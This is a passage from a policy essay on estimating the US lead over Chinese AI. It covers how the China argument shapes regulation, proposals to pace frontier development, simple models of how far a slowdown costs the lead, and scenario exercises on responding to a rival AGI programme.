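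Other companies have used China to argue for lighter rules. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting work on facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan included looser copyright rules for training data and mentioned China more than 30 times.

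The closest thing to a false intelligence report about foreign AI dates from 2017. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned people in American intelligence about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One of the officials came to see the warning as a sales pitch.

Transformer shows that the industry often uses the China argument, but not that the argument changes decisions. The Pentagon may have wanted Scale's and Palantir's products anyway. DeepSeek's R1 model can hardly have been the reason Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, because he revoked it on the day R1 came out. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said afterwards that R1 showed Trump had been right. The article's author and publisher also have interests of their own. The author co-wrote the study that much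 of the article relies on, and Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported two research organisations that appear to have influenced Biden's policy.

Companies also have different interests in the rivalry. Nvidia, which would like to sell more chips to China, calls export controls misguided. Anthropic wants strong controls, and argued in a May 2026 paper that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. Tarun Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of ignoring evidence against its beliefs.

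Anthropic would gain if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, although it has given up customers by refusing to serve companies with Chinese majority owners. People who want more regulation at home have a reason to prefer a low estimate of Chinese AI, because a country with a large lead seems to give up less by slowing down.

### How much time does a lead buy?

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wants each leading company to admit outside evaluators. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree, with government help, on limits to the pace of development, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

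According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Setting the length of a slowdown therefore requires an accurate estimate of that lead. Companies lose time they could have spent on safety if officials underestimate it, while a slowdown based on an overestimate might let China overtake.

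On this rule, a seven-month lead provides only seven months, well short of the year or two that Amodei wants. But the rule holds only if Chinese developers keep up their speed while American ones slow down. ChinaTalk expects them to slow down too, because they learn from American models, buy older training data cheaply and copy methods that American companies have already proved. It cites an estimate by the policy group IFP that the American advantage in computing should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead in half. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slower American progress would leave less for Chinese companies to steal.

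A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the lead is L months, that American companies fall s months behind their own schedule, and that a share d of this delay passes on to China. The lead shrinks by (1 − d)s, so American companies can slow down by

s = L/(1 − d)

before they lose it. The table gives this limit in months.

| Lead | No delay passes on | A quarter passes on | Half passes on |
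|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (DeepSeek's own tests) | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 7 months (Epoch AI's average) | 7 | 9.3 | 14 |
| 9 months (adding ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models) | 9 | 12 | 18 |

Doubling the lead has the same effect as raising d from zero to one half. Nobody has measured d directly. IFP's figure gives some support for a value of one half, but it is an estimate of what Chinese companies gain from American models today. If a slowdown began, those companies could keep learning from already released models for a while, so d might start lower.

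The effect on the lead also depends on the kind of slowdown. ChinaTalk expects that limiting American companies' computing, or their use of AI to automate research, would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. If companies kept building at full speed but delayed releasing their models, the lead might grow. The delay would give them more time for testing, but it would not slow the growth in capability that worries Amodei.

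In November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called this "very substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead but more than two-thirds of a two-month one. But the delay probably did not reduce the American lead, because other American companies carried on, with Google having released four new models since mid-October.

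Amodei wants Congress to make every American company wait 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor. At worst, the wait would use up all of a two-month lead, but it would probably use up less, because older models could continue the research. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to giving Amodei so much influence over the pace, because his company is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

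*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full pause, partly because Amodei does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei considers the American lead large enough for reasonable precautions. Thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes.

For some people no measurement would change the decision. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes Trump, who opposes a slowdown, as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who believes this has little reason to give up any of the lead, whether it is two months or twelve. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a mathematical model of a two-player race, in which the players' choices depend on:

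- the gap in capability
- the size of the winner's advantage
- the cost of losing control of AI
- uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all

Tests of Chinese models measure only the first of these. Trump's remark is about the second, and in the model a large advantage for the winner leaves less room for any agreement.

### Two Moonshots

RAND has tested how people might react to an alarming estimate. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise in which participants advised the president under a simulated National Security Advisor. They first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then they learned that a leading American company had passed a performance threshold it claimed was AGI and that the company wanted direct government support.

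The intelligence described a decision, a budget and a deadline, but none of these shows that China could succeed. Participants realised they would need to judge the technical claims behind the deadline, and asked for the government to be able to do this. They often favoured more investment and looser energy regulation, and they discussed giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

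The participants' advice on China depended mostly on beliefs that the intelligence could not settle. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who feared falling behind more than they feared AI itself wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

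All six runs used the same scenario, so they cannot show what participants would have done with a milder report. But they suggest that two officials could accept the same estimate of Chinese AI and recommend opposite policies.

### Stopping a rival's project

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers responses beyond spending more or moving faster. It recommends a scenario exercise on whether, when and how Washington should try to block a Chinese AGI project, but doesn't advocate an attack. It also advises the government to track the inputs to AGI, open diplomatic channels with Beijing, and prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

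Intervening against a foreign project would require much better evidence than speeding up American research. Suppose that officials put the chance that a secret project exists at 70 percent, the chance that it would succeed at 70 percent and the chance that intervention would stop it at 70 percent. The chance that intervention would prevent a Chinese AGI would then be only 34 percent. To justify intervening, the harm from a Chinese AGI would have to be almost three times the harm from the intervention, which could include a war between nuclear powers. In March 1945 Groves could have a German uranium plant bombed on weaker evidence because the United States was already at war with Germany. A raid on a data centre might also fail because a copy of the model could survive on a portable drive.

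A country might not even know when to act. CNAS distinguishes the period when one country is about to reach AGI from the period after it has done so, but warns that the two could be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. It also doubts that AGI would automatically make a country dominant, since the country would still have to turn it into wealth or military power.

Beijing also estimates how advanced American AI is. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they believed that American companies were close to AGI. They could see an overwhelming American lead, which Washington would consider safe, as a reason to act early.

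Chinese officials already distrust Amodei's proposal. His essay calling for a slowdown also asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports the commerce ministry's hostile reply. There is also some evidence that American talk of a race weakens those in China who want caution. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan, about a race for "global dominance", had made it hard to argue for safety rules in China. This single remark is thin evidence that Chinese policy has changed.

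### Should planners assume the worst?

The case for assuming the worst about Chinese AI is the same as the Cold War argument, but with higher stakes. If the first country to build a very powerful system could keep its advantage permanently, underestimating China's progress might be an irreversible mistake, while overestimating it would only waste money.

The last step is wrong if speed makes AI more dangerous. Suppose that a slowdown lowers the chance of losing control of American systems by x and raises the chance that China takes a lasting lead by y. If the harms are C and D, slowing down is better when

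xC > yD

Suppose a slowdown would cut the risk of losing control of AI by 5 percentage points. If China overtaking would be an equally bad disaster, the slowdown is worth it as long as it raises that risk by less than 5 points. Exaggerating either risk can change the answer. A planner who assumes that a slowdown would certainly let China overtake puts the increase at 100 points, and would refuse to slow down unless losing control were more than 20 times as bad. A planner who instead assumes the worst about American systems will favour almost any slowdown.

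Bauschard finds a related inconsistency in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI could escape human control but assumes, when it discusses China, that Chinese AI will obey the state. Amodei does mention that Chinese projects would run the same risks, so the inconsistency is only partial. If those risks are high, a Chinese system that escaped control could be a disaster for Beijing as well, and a lead would be worth less to either country.

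Worst-case planning makes more sense for precautions that do not speed up development. Protecting model weights from theft and strengthening defences against cyberattacks would be useful whether China is two months or two years behind. These measures also do little to increase the risk of losing control of AI.

### Private companies and short leads

In the 1950s the US government paid for bombers and missiles, so an estimate of Soviet weapons could affect American production through the budget. Private companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on American data centres, and they compete mainly for customers and investors. American rivals are only a few months apart, so they would have strong reasons to hurry even if China had no AI industry. Estimates of foreign AI probably influence export controls and safety rules more than they influence how fast companies build.

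When leads are short, mistaken estimates can also be exposed sooner. The forecasts behind the missile gap stood for almost four years, but a new Chinese model can overturn an estimate of the lead within months. Congress is unlikely to revise a law that often, so a legally required slowdown based on today's lead could soon be too long or too short.

Eisenhower could not publish the photographs that contradicted the bomber gap. Today anyone can test a Chinese open-weight model, which makes it much harder to exaggerate what the model can do. Outsiders could not test a model built by a secret state project like the one in RAND's exercise.
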